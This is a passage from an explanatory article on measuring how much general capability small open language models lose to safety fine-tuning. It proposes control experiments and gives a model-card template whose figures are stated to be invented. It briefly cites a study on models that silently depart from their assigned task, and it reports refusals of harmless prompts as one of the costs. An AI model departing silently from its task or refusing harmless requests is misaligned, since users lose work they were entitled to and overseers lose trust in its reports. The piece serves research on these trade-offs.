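Ai2 has released the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of Olmo 3 7B, so other people can measure some of the trade-off themselves. *Olmo 3 7B Instruct OPSA*, the model card for a derived model, lists these versions by name. Anyone can run new tests on all of them, including tests Ai2 left out, such as how compression affects refusals.

The training data is also public, so an outsider could run the missing SFT experiment. About 110,000 of the 2.15 million examples in the Instruct data are safety examples. Replacing them with ordinary examples and retraining from the same checkpoint would give a control for Ai2's published SFT model, and would take roughly the 100 card-hours estimated above. However, the starting checkpoint had already seen about 90,000 safety examples in the Think stage, so the experiment would measure only how a second round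 of safety data affects capability. A control with no safety data in either stage would require repeating the Think fine-tuning, which used 13 times as many tokens.

Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 is closer to the size that runs comfortably on a phone. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) announced the model in July 2025 and described how the company built it. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B Base*, the company trained the pretrained model on 140 billion tokens of reasoning data, then applied SFT and preference training. The European Open Source AI Index lists the base and finished models' weights, the training code and a fine-tuning dataset as public. These are enough for an outsider to train a version without the safety examples, if they can identify those examples in the data.

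Outside researchers have already used releases like these. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares several checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, an earlier Ai2 model, to find the training stage at which models begin to depart silently from their assigned task. One checkpoint is labelled "NoSaf", apparently because it was trained without safety data. Most releases lack this control. Running ordinary ability tests on it and on the normal SFT checkpoint would give a direct estimate of how much capability an 8B model loses when safety data is included.

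A few research groups deliberately release a control model. dlab-spp's *vanilla 3b base*, a 3-billion-parameter model with ordinary pretraining and no safety intervention, was published as a baseline for models that had one. The card for one treated model, dlab-spp's *mt 3b instruct*, lists a fine-tuning mix of 300,000 examples, 10% of them safety prompts. If the control's chat version had the same fine-tuning, comparing the two chat models isolates the effect of the pretraining intervention. The comparison wouldn't measure any capability lost to the 30,000 safety prompts, because both models would have trained on them.

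In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, outside researchers Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models of 8 and 9 billion parameters to refuse, comparing plain SFT, SFT on written safety reasoning, and preference training. They wanted a method that improved safety without reducing general ability, spread refusal across many parts of the model, and left it easy to correct with small edits. No method did all three. Some may still have preserved general ability, but the result is a reason to ask developers for numbers when they say safety training didn't reduce it.

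Olmicro, Ai2's newest small release, might make a good starting point. It is a family of small base models, which Local Model Watch covered on December 1, 2026 in *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開*. Because these are base models, whoever turns one into a chat model can train the control from the beginning.

### A template for reporting the cost

The template below would fit on a model card. The entries are invented, for a 3-billion-parameter chat model.

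| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Control | Same SFT and DPO, with 8,000 safety examples replaced by ordinary ones |
| Harmful requests answered, control and release | 41% and 4% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts refused | 2% and 6% |
| Capability cost, with 90% interval | GSM8K 1.2 points (−0.3 to 2.7), IFEval 3.0 points (0.9 to 5.1) |
| Largest acceptable loss, set in advance | 2 points, not ruled out on either test |
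| Refused or unreadable answers on ability tests | 0.4% for the control, 1.9% for the release |
| Training runs and questions | Three seeds per version, 1,319 and 541 questions |
| The file that ships (4-bit) | Harmful 6%, harmless refused 7%, GSM8K a further 0.8 points lower |
| Guard model | None in these tests |

Replacing the safety examples instead of deleting them, as Yoon and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B, keeps the amount of training equal. The row for refused and unreadable answers helps readers judge how much of the drop in IFEval score reflects lost ability. If the budget covers only one extra training run, that run should be the control, because the capability loss can't be estimated without one. An estimate from a single seed will be uncertain, and developers should note this in the model card.
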